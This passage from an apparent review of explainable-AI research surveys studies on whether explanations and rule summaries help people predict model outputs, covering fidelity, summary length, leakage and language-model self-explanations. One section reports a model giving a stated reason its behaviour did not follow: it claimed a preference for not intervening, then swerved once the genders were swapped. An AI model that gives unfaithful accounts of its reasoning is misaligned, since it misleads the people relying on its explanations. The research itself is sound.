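| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel they understood more, but by the end their average rating was lower than before they had seen any explanations. People with a moderator lost confidence when they had to describe the model in writing. The online group, who spent less than half as long exploring the table, stayed confident until they saw their scores. Taking the test didn't lower either group's confidence.

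People did poorly on the test. Six of the eight questions asked which of five ranges contained the model's risk estimate, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. People with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers and those online averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Everyone saw explanations before the test, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped. People may also have lowered their final ratings just because they learned they had done badly. Even so, people who had rated their understanding above the middle of the scale predicted only about a third of the answers correctly.

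Six participants thought aloud as they worked, which helps explain why. They looked down the columns for rules that always held, then used unusual cases to test them. All six realized that features affected each other, but they often misjudged how much. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that gender also mattered. Some assumed that if having two dependents changed the risk in one direction, having more would change it further, and called the model illogical when this turned out to be wrong. Participants also found it hard to tell whether an odd case was an exception or a sign of a wider pattern.

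Some participants asked for groups of similar applicants whose features had consistent effects, which amounts to asking for a summary of at least part of the model.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied what people infer from a single explanation. They gave 200 online participants four kinds of explanation of models that estimated a patient's risk of disease. The two local kinds were a chart of how a patient's result would change with two of their measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, and a description of a small change that would move the patient from high to low risk. The two global kinds were a ranking of features by importance and the model itself.

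For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". For the chart, one such statement was that glucose and body mass index were the most influential of all seven factors for this patient. Participants couldn't infer this because the chart holds the other five factors constant.

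| Explanation | Correct when the explanation gave the answer |
|---|---|
| Chart of two measurements | 85% |
| Ranking of features | 68% |
| Small change that alters the result | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

On the statements that nobody could settle, people scored highest, at 39%, with explanations that named a small change. They scored significantly lower with the other three types of explanation, although guessing among three options would give 33%. The easiest explanations to read were among the most likely to mislead. People who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were also more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't.

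The models were simple enough for the explanations to be completely accurate, so inaccuracy can't account for these mistakes. The format of the questions might account for some, since people may feel that a quiz question ought to have an answer. Participants also saw each kind of explanation only once, for a different patient and disease, and might have learned its limits with practice. The problem isn't specific to local explanations either. People who saw the global ranking drew unsupported conclusions about individual patients, the reverse of what Chromik's participants did.

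### Adding up the scores by computer

If people are bad at generalizing from local explanations, software could do it for them. The usual method is to average the size of each feature's attributions across all cases, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and rank the features by that average. The resulting global summary looks simple but is easy to misread.

Suppose two loan models both use time in the current job. Each of these groups has the same number of applicants, and the numbers are attributions for that feature:

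| Applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income, long in job | +12 | +12 |
| Lower income, new to job | −12 | −12 |
| Higher income, long in job | +12 | −12 |
| Higher income, new to job | −12 | +12 |
| **Average, ignoring signs** | **12** | **12** |

In Model A, a long time in the job always helps. In Model B, it helps people with lower incomes and hurts people with higher ones. Both models get the same score of 12, so an officer who saw only the ranking would know that job history matters but not whom it helps. Keeping the signs would not help, because both averages would be zero.

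Averages can also obscure how many people a feature affects. Okeson and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had the third-highest average, 0.73, but were among the three strongest features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were among the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range, the gap between their highest and lowest attributions, because they very strongly affected the predictions for a few unusual people.

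The team interviewed ten people who build or study machine learning models. All ten used these averaged rankings in their work, although they knew averages could be a problem. Seven of them returned for a second interview, in which they described a model first using the standard ranking and then using three more, based on the range, the range without extreme cases, and how often a feature was in the top three.

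With four rankings, the participants became less sure that they understood the model. Five of the seven looked into features that the rankings placed differently, and one found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, almost certainly a data error. More detailed charts had been available from the start, but they hadn't made the participants more cautious. Okeson and colleagues regard the added doubt as a success. That seems reasonable, but they didn't test whether doubtful participants could predict the model's behavior better than confident ones. Several participants worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in practice.

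### Checking a general claim against every explanation

A different approach is to let people generalize and then measure how often they are right. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) does this by turning a general belief about local explanations into a precise claim that a computer can check against thousands of cases.

In one film review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48 and "for" an attribution close to zero. A reader might conclude that the model gives strongly positive words a lot of credit and ignores common words such as "the" and "of". As a precise claim, the first half becomes "words at least as positive as 'memorable' have attributions of 0.48 or more". ExSum scores such a claim in three ways:

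- **Coverage** is the share of all words that the claim is about. Here it is 1.6%.
- **Validity** is how often the claim is true of those words. Here it is only 3.1%.
- **Sharpness** is the probability that a random word's attribution falls outside the claimed range. Here it is 99.8%, so the claim is very specific as well as usually wrong.

Widening the range to anything from −0.01 to 1 raises validity to 90.4%, but sharpness falls to 28.6%, and the claim amounts to little more than "positive words rarely count against a review". The belief about common words also does badly, since their attributions fall between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time.

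Zhou and colleagues then simulated people who generalize from one, ten or thirty reviews. Claims based on one review were unreliable. With ten, only one of the methods they tried produced a claim valid more than 80% of the time, and that claim was about common words. Recording a separate range for each word worked better, but after thirty reviews it had produced more than 500 rules, often with very different ranges for similar words. This seriously weakens the hope that users will learn a model from repeated cases, because few people would study even thirty explanations this carefully.

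The researchers did better when they wrote claims with the help of software and tested them on 300 reviews. Their nine claims covered every word and were valid for 89.4% of words in new reviews. However, the ranges in the claims were so wide that a random attribution would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time. The team took about three hours to write each set of claims.

ExSum is useful mainly for showing how little a few explanations establish. Even a valid ExSum claim predicts attributions, not outputs. Someone could know that "memorable" usually counts toward a positive label and still not know whether the model will label a mixed review as positive.

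### When a language model explains its own answer

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which often contain a general principle. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "do dolphins swim?" because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect it to answer yes for starfish. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader. For longer outputs, such as summaries of news stories, even a good explanation can only narrow down the possible outputs, because nobody could predict the exact wording.

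Researchers test an explanation of a single decision by asking someone to predict the model's answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this design. The predictor sees the model's original answer both times, so any improvement should come from the explanation.

The most favorable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, for example about whether two patients had heart disease. The patients differed in at most two features. Because explanations can't help much when predictions are already good, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that each model's explanations achieved:

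gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 33%. The 18 models had gains of between 11% and 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

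But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

All the predictors in this study were language models, not people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also used language models as predictors, and found no benefit from the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models, one small and one large. Further training made the Qwen models' explanations more useful to weak predictors but harmful to strong ones, because the explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the kinds of task were different. If so, a good result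 on closely matched patients may not carry over to the varied requests people make of a chatbot.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions that GPT-4, by now an old model, had answered, and had them predict its answers to follow-up questions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car was followed by one about a sports car. With GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

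Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but an increase of 2 percentage points in such a small study is weak support. The effect also varied with the kind of follow-up question, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. Language models that did the same task improved by about 15 to 30 points on average, so results from simulated users may greatly overstate the benefit to real people.

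The volunteers' comments show when the explanations helped. If GPT-4 had stated a principle that also answered the follow-up question, people applied it and were often right. If the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned, they had to guess. Sometimes a convincing detail made them abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took it as evidence of how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

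## How long a summary can get before readers stop benefiting

A local explanation can be brief because it covers one case, but a global summary covers many, so its writer must decide how much detail to include. Adding rules usually makes a summary more exact, but it also takes longer to read and gives people more chances to make a mistake.

A short summary can cause two problems that are easy to confuse. If the lender replaces its black box with the short rule list, officers can always work out the output, but the list may be less accurate than the black box at predicting who will repay. If the lender instead keeps the black box and uses the list only to describe it, lending decisions stay as good as before, but officers will sometimes expect the wrong output because the list is not completely faithful to the model.

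### What a short model loses in accuracy

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the first drawback by comparing their decision sets with other models on records of about 86,000 defendants, 22,000 school students and 150,000 patients. They scored each model by its AUC, which is roughly the probability that it ranks a random case with a given outcome above a random case without it. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The other models included a random forest and a gradient boosting model, black boxes that each combined 50 decision trees.

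| Model | Bail outcomes | School graduation | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| CN2 (older rule-learning method) | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Random forest | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| Gradient boosting | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |

The decision sets were one to three points behind the random forest. But CN2, which also produces unordered if-then rules, did about as well as the black boxes and had the highest score on the medical data. Using rules therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all here, which supports Rudin's claim that readable models can compete with black boxes. Unlike the decision sets' method, CN2 is not specifically designed to keep its rules short.

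The team also removed the two parts of their own scoring formula that reward brevity and built the medical decision set again:

| Medical model | Rules | Conditions per rule | Total conditions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set | 12 | 3.17 | 38 | 61.19 |
| Same method, no reward for brevity | 14 | 6.88 | 96 | 63.64 |
| CN2 | 38 | 9.78 | 372 | 64.78 |

Without the reward for brevity, the decision set closed about nine tenths of the gap with the random forest, but a reader would have had to read two and a half times as many conditions. The longer rules helped readers in one way, by overlapping less. A rule with more conditions fits fewer patients, so it is less likely to conflict with another rule.

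The team didn't test how much easier the short decision set is to use than the longer one, so it's unclear whether the difference justifies losing 2.45 points of AUC. Each Stanford student saw either the short set or a rule list, but never the longer set. The team also didn't use tests on readers to set its upper limits of 15 rules and an average of ten conditions per rule.

### What a short summary loses in fidelity

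A surrogate has to match the black box, mistakes included, so the fidelity it loses when shortened has to be measured separately. In their work on MUSE, Lakkaraju and colleagues plotted fidelity against length for summaries of a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression. MUSE matched the network in about 80% of cases when its rules averaged ten conditions each. The other methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well. The earlier paper on BETA gives about 85% for rules of ten conditions, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

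MUSE's advantage was that its rules were shorter. When the team counted rules instead of conditions, ordinary decision sets did as well as MUSE. Counting conditions also overstates MUSE's length, because it repeats an outer condition such as "women of 50 or older" for every rule inside it, although a reader needs to read it only once.

Even so, these summaries are long. The team allowed up to 20 rules, which at ten conditions each would make 200 conditions. Few people could memorize that many, and one prediction in five would still be wrong.

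The invented loan model shows why each additional rule tends to help less than the last. Its rule list can start from nothing and grow one rule at a time:

| Rules in the list | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| None (always approve) | 61.5% |
| Missed payment, decline. Otherwise approve. | 73.5% |
| Missed payment, decline. Debt under 30%, approve. Otherwise decline. | 81.5% |
| The same, with "income of $60,000 or more, approve" before the last line | 87.5% |
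| The same, with an exception at the top that approves people like Ines | 88.5% |

The first rule adds 12 percentage points and the fourth adds one. The fourth is also the most complicated, since it applies only to people who missed a payment, have debts under 30% of their income and earn at least $60,000. No further rule based on these three features and cutoffs would help. To match the model more closely, the list would have to use finer bands or add time in the job as a feature, which would give readers more to check for every applicant.

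### What extra length costs the reader

A summary's layout affects how long it can get before people struggle with it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. A decision table is a grid that shows combinations of conditions and the output for each. Oblique rules have conditions that combine several features in one calculation, such as "income minus twice the debt is above $20,000". Business students who had never used any of the formats worked out a model's outputs, checked statements about it and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and most of them preferred that format.

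That result favors tables for newcomers, but a table grows quickly as the number of features rises. Three yes-or-no features need eight entries and ten need 1,024, unless the author can merge entries with the same output. The students' success with tables therefore doesn't show that a table would suit a model with forty inputs.

The size of the whole summary may also matter less than the size of the part a reader has to use. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees with three to 11 endpoints. The number of levels people had to go down to find the answer predicted difficulty best, ahead of the number of endpoints or branches. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most questions have answers near the top.

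Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested which kinds of complexity slow people down in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* They wrote decision sets by hand and varied one aspect at a time. The rules described imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one version, people saw an alien's situation, rules about its food preferences and a suggested meal, and judged whether the meal fitted the rules. Another version used symptoms and medicines. The team recruited 600 online workers and analyzed responses from the 452 who passed a practice test.

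Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, repeated the work with 900 new recruits and added two tasks, in which participants predicted the output themselves and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a suggestion right or wrong. The researchers excluded more than half of the recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, which left 367.

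Both teams estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer. The first number in each cell is for recipes and the second is for medicines:

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more item in each output | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
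| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a relevant term | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of facts that the rules treat as a unit. For example, one set of rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and used the word in a later rule. People were faster when the rules spelled out the full combination wherever it was needed, although both teams had expected such names to save time. For the loan model, this suggests writing "debt of 30% or more and income under $60,000" each time instead of defining such people as "stretched". The participants saw each set of rules only once, so a name might still help loan officers who used it every day.

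People took about 26 to 30 seconds longer with ten lines of rules than with two in the first study, but only eight or nine seconds longer in the second. The studies used different tasks and rules, so neither figure is a general estimate of the time each extra line adds. In the part of the second study that varied length, the kind of question affected time more than the eight extra lines did. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to predict an output, and they made more mistakes.

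Length had much less effect on accuracy. In the first study, accuracy fell slightly as lines were added, and the decline was clear only with medicines. But with medicines, people were slightly more accurate when there were more concepts, perhaps because harder rules made them concentrate. In the second study, neither lines nor concepts had a significant effect on accuracy.

This is encouraging for longer summaries, but both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could deal with harder rules by taking more time. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might make more mistakes instead. The practice tests also screened out many people who found even simple rules difficult. No participant saw more than ten lines, apart from definitions, so the studies didn't test how people would manage with the 38 rules that CN2 produced.

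### When visible detail hides a mistake

Length can also affect whether people notice that a model is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while the other used eight features. The two versions gave the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments in the test.

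The researchers varied how they presented the model but kept its predictions the same. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its output, while everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. After practicing on ten apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for each new one, saw its prediction, then estimated the price themselves.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula and had only the practice examples. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided all the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States. The researchers hadn't planned to single out the eight-feature group, but the result is worth taking seriously because it appeared in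 two large experiments.

The eight-feature formula had perfect fidelity, so its poor results must come from the difficulty of using it. Working out a price meant multiplying and adding eight numbers, and people may have given up and guessed. With rules, a reader usually just has to find one that fits, which is easier than adding up eight effects. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about formulas with many parts, but it doesn't show that eight rules would be too many.

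Being better at predicting the model didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. All the groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prices.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full value of every bathroom. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, and their estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were also further from the sale price.

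In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. Seeing the formula did not make them correct the model less, possibly because they had already noticed the strange layouts. A fourth experiment tested that idea with 800 people and only the two-feature model. Without a warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. With a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant.

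The researchers attribute the harm to information overload. The warning's success fits that account, but even a formula with only two features caused the problem, so shortening a summary may not remove the risk. A reader applying a summary of any length may pay less attention to the case itself. For example, a loan officer checking an application against the rule list could overlook an income with an extra zero.

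Seeing the formula can still help people who have time to study it. The researchers saw that the formula added a large amount to the price for each bathroom, and they designed test apartments that it would misprice as a result. Participants had to notice the same problem while estimating one price after another.

### Fidelity and reading accuracy together

A summary helps someone predict a model only if it matches the model and the person applies it correctly. Suppose the model has two possible outputs. Let *F* be the probability that the summary matches the model, and *R* the probability that the reader applies the summary correctly. The reader makes a correct prediction when both go right. The reader also does so when both go wrong, because with only two outputs the second mistake cancels the first. If the two kinds of mistake are independent:

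probability of predicting the model = *FR* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *R*)

Here is an invented example that compares a short summary with a long one:

| | Three rules | Twelve rules |
|---|---|---|
| Summary matches the model (*F*) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Reader applies it correctly (*R*) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Both right | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Both wrong | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| **Reader predicts the model** | **0.770** | **0.752** |

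The longer summary matches the model much more closely, but readers predict slightly worse with it. The result depends on how much accuracy readers lose to the extra length. The two summaries would work equally well if readers applied the twelve rules correctly 82% of the time. If readers applied them correctly 95% of the time, as they do with three rules, they would predict the model correctly 87.8% of the time, and the longer summary would be clearly better.

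The alien experiments suggest that careful readers with the rules in front of them may lose little accuracy over this range of lengths. For them, the more faithful summary is probably better. The case for the shorter one is stronger when people are in a hurry or have to rely on memory.

The formula also shows when to stop adding rules. Suppose officers apply each loan list correctly 95% of the time. Adding the second rule raises fidelity from 73.5% to 81.5%, so it helps unless it lowers their reading accuracy below about 84%. Adding the fourth, the exception for people like Ines, raises fidelity by only one point, so it does harm if their reading accuracy falls below about 93.8%, a drop of little more than one point.

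Real mistakes may not be independent, because readers could misapply the summary in the same cases where it is wrong, such as those that nearly fit several rules. More mistakes would then cancel, and the true figure would be somewhat higher. With six possible diseases instead of two outputs, mistakes would cancel much less often. If the model gave one output 80% of the time, always guessing that output would be more accurate than using either summary in the example.

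### Ways to relax the limit

Showing readers only the part that answers their question can make a long summary manageable. People who used MUSE summaries customized to each question took about half as long to answer as those with a fixed summary. In a separate simulation, Lakkaraju and colleagues had MUSE organize its summary around randomly chosen features, repeated this 100 times, and compared the results with ordinary decision sets and rule lists built separately for each group of people. At the same fidelity, MUSE used 22% fewer rules than the decision sets and 38% fewer than the rule lists. Customization can therefore shorten both the summary and the search for an answer, if users know which features to ask about.

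Layering gives readers a short overview first and lets them open the details they need. An officer could choose "missed payment" and see only how the model treats applicants who missed one. The tree study supports this approach, since people had more trouble with answers many levels down than with large trees. But every layer adds a step, so answers to the most common questions should be near the top. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, although they didn't test this.

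Better layout can make a summary faster to read without shortening it. In a crowdsourced experiment, *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) found that people read rules faster when each feature always appeared in the same position. Replacing symbols such as "≥ 50" with small graphics also sped up reading, but by less. Neither change reduced accuracy. Lining up the features makes a set of rules look more like a table, which may partly explain why business students did so well with tables.

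The most effective change may be to let people look up rules instead of remembering them. If a lender displays the rules next to each application, software can highlight the one that fits, and the length of the full list hardly matters. But the loan officer is then reading one rule about one case, which is close to a local explanation. Looking up rules is most useful when some of the applicant's details are missing, because otherwise the software could just run the model.

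Very short summaries may stay in memory, which would help people who have to anticipate a model without any help on the screen. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before showing them the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula with earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's than other people did. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the values of a bathroom and a square foot. The pilot didn't ask people to predict the model, so this is only indirect evidence that a two-part summary is short enough to remember.

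### An experiment with summaries of different lengths

None of these studies gave people summaries of different lengths for the same black box and then measured how well they predicted its output. An experiment could use a single algorithm to summarize one loan model in 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 rules. Each participant would study one summary, and a comparison group would see only past applicants and the model's decisions. Everyone would then predict the model's decisions for new applicants, including some decisions that the summaries get wrong.

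Participants would make one set of predictions with the summary on the screen, then another without it for different applicants. A third set a week later would test what they remembered. For some applicants, the researchers would also ask what the summary implies, regardless of what the model decided. This would measure reading accuracy separately and show whether the formula above predicts the results. Half of the participants could work under a time limit, since people with unlimited time can make up for a summary's length by reading slowly.

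To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 77% and 75.2% in the invented example, such an experiment would need about 8,800 predictions for each summary, or roughly 300 people making 30 predictions each. It would need more if some people are consistently better at predicting than others. But the most useful differences would probably be bigger, and so easier to detect. If predictions made with the summary on the screen kept improving up to 24 rules, for example, while predictions from memory were best with three, developers would have good reason to write a long summary for reference and a short one for training.

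## Which kind of explanation lets people predict the model better

Comparing a global summary with local explanations is harder than comparing two summaries of different lengths, because a local explanation often reveals the output people are asked to predict. Ignoring this makes local explanations look better than they are, but removing every explanation during the test may understate how useful rules are when users can consult them, as they normally would.

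### How a test can favor one side

Researchers use two main kinds of simulation test. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the model's output, such as whether a loan model will approve Ines. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of the input, such as whether the model would have approved Karl if he hadn't missed a payment.

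Leakage happens when an explanation gives away the output that people are supposed to predict. Suppose loan officers take a forward test and see a feature attribution for each test applicant. Karl's numbers add up to −52. Anyone who knows that the average score is 62, and that the model approves only scores above 50, can work out that Karl's score is 10 and that the model refused him. They could do this even if the features had no names. Invented results for such a test might look like this:

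| Stage of the test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Before the officers see any attributions | 70% |
| With each test applicant's attribution on the screen | 98% |
| With new applicants, after the attributions disappear | 70% |

The attributions raise scores by 28 points, but the officers learn nothing they can use on the next applicant. A rule list can't leak the answer this way, because it is the same for every applicant and the officer has to find the rule that fits. A forward test that shows explanations of the test cases therefore favors local explanations.

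Counterfactual tests largely avoid the problem, because people already know the original output and have to predict the output for an edited input. They can also show where an explanation misleads. If the edit removes Karl's missed payment, an officer who adds back the 48 points he lost for it gets a score of 58 and predicts approval. That is probably right, since the model approved 170 of the 200 people with Karl's income and debt bands and no missed payment. If the edit instead raises Karl's income to $80,000, adding back the 20 points he lost for income gives a score of 30, so the officer predicts a refusal. But the model approved 30 of the 50 people with that profile.

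Explanations that people write often leak, meaning that they give away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) used a language model to estimate how often this happens, and got about 85% for one dataset and 97% for another. The paper doesn't treat leakage as a fault, since a good reason for an answer will often reveal it. It measures the benefit separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then averages the two. If the benefits were 30 points and 2 points, the adjusted benefit would be 16. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) objects that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem, and withholds explanations during the test instead.

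Researchers replace people with language models because tests with people are hard to run at scale, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language models can bypass the explanations.

### Taking the explanation away

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) compared both arrangements. Participants had experience with machine learning and studied 32 practice examples before answering 12 questions about individual photographs. In one task, they chose which of two models was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. One model detected trains and buses, and the other, trained on mislabeled photographs, mostly detected cars. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's output.

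Some participants saw highlights on the photographs from SmoothGrad or GradCAM, two standard ways of marking the areas that influenced a model. Others saw artificial "oracle" highlights, which the researchers designed to leak. Most test photographs with the same answer had the same pattern of highlighting. Each cell gives accuracy when people saw the highlights only during practice, then when they also had them during the test:

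| Highlights | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of a blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% / 48.9% | 65.3% / 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% / 66.7% | 63.1% / 58.3% |
| Oracle | 72.2% / 75.6% | 54.2% / 68.1% |

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without highlights. The study was small, so it could have missed moderate effects. Surprisingly, even highlights that practically gave people the answer didn't significantly improve their scores, though such leakage helps only if people notice it.

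The highlights also changed how people approached the questions. Among those who had them only during practice, 39% mentioned comparing a test photograph with similar examples, compared with 6% of those who had them throughout. Ordinary highlights may also have distracted people from a simple pattern. When the model classified a photograph as having no train or bus, blurring the photograph didn't change its answer. Of the people without highlights, 83% mentioned this, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM.

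### Hase and Bansal's controlled test

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to measure the effect of explanations without leakage or lucky guesses distorting the results. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 of their predictions about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

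In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They studied the same 16 cases again with explanations, then repeated their predictions for the new cases without being able to look anything up. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited cases, first without explanations of the original cases and then with them. Hong and Roth later used a similar before-and-after design to test a language model's explanations of its own answers.

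The design had four safeguards:

- The explained cases were different from the cases students had to predict.
- Students first made predictions after seeing examples without explanations, which gave a baseline.
- The model was right on half the cases and wrong on the other half. The income model was normally right about 83% of the time, so on ordinary cases a student could have scored well by guessing people's true incomes and ignoring the model.
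- Students had to predict every case, unlike in the earlier anchors study, which let them skip cases.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw each kind of explanation. The left two columns and the right two divide the same predictions in different ways.

| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
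| *Accuracy before explanations* | *70.7%* | *62.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Steps to an edited case with the opposite output | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Most similar prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| All four | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped with the income data, and prototypes helped with counterfactual questions. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so neither finding is secure. Most of the estimates also had a margin of error of about 8 to 12 points, so the study could have missed useful effects. The prototypes came from a specially built network, so a lender couldn't simply add them to an existing black-box model.

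LIME may have done better with income data than with reviews because every person is described by the same few features. If a student learns that education pushed one person's result up, the lesson may apply to the next person too, but a lesson about the word "bittersweet" is useless for a review that doesn't contain it. In one counterfactual question, the anchor for a positive review was just the word "bittersweet", and the edit replaced it with "teary". The anchor no longer applied, so students couldn't use it to work out that the model's output had changed to negative.

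Students also said it was hard to remember what they had learned during practice. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they had learned. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may have been no relationship.

The study is good evidence that many local explanations do little to help people predict a model's behavior once researchers prevent leakage. It didn't test global summaries, so it doesn't show that they do better. In *Why not both?* (2023), people who had seen explanations did better on simulation questions than people who had seen only predictions, but the explanations contained both global and local information.

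### Editing reviews to change a classifier's output

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of explanation more directly, using models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time at this task, so they have few ideas of their own about how a good model would do it. The main model, a neural network for processing text called BERT, was right 89.8% of the time.

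The 173 online workers each spent about 90 minutes on 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's output and then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or changed its answer. They could see the model's response to every edit. Edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion of the hotel, so workers could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent rude staff. Workers saw explanations only during practice, after they had guessed. A test review followed every two practice reviews, so they didn't have to remember much for long.

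About 25 workers saw each kind of explanation:

- **LIME** highlighted the words that mattered most in that review.
- **Integrated gradients**, another local method, did the same by measuring how BERT's output changes as the text moves from a neutral starting point to the real review.
- **Surrogate highlights** came from a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight. The researchers trained it to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews, and its fidelity was 88.2%.
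- **Surrogate highlights with word lists** added the 20 words that pointed most strongly to "genuine" and the 20 that pointed most strongly to "fake".

These are the results for BERT. The edits are those that workers made during the test, when they no longer had explanations:

| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses of the output | Reviews whose output workers changed | Average fall in confidence |
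|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Surrogate highlights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Surrogate highlights with word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

Workers who had seen the word lists changed the output more than twice as often as those who had seen no explanation. Neither local method helped during the test. Integrated gradients helped during practice, but the benefit disappeared when the highlights were removed, as one would expect if people were following the highlights without learning much from them.

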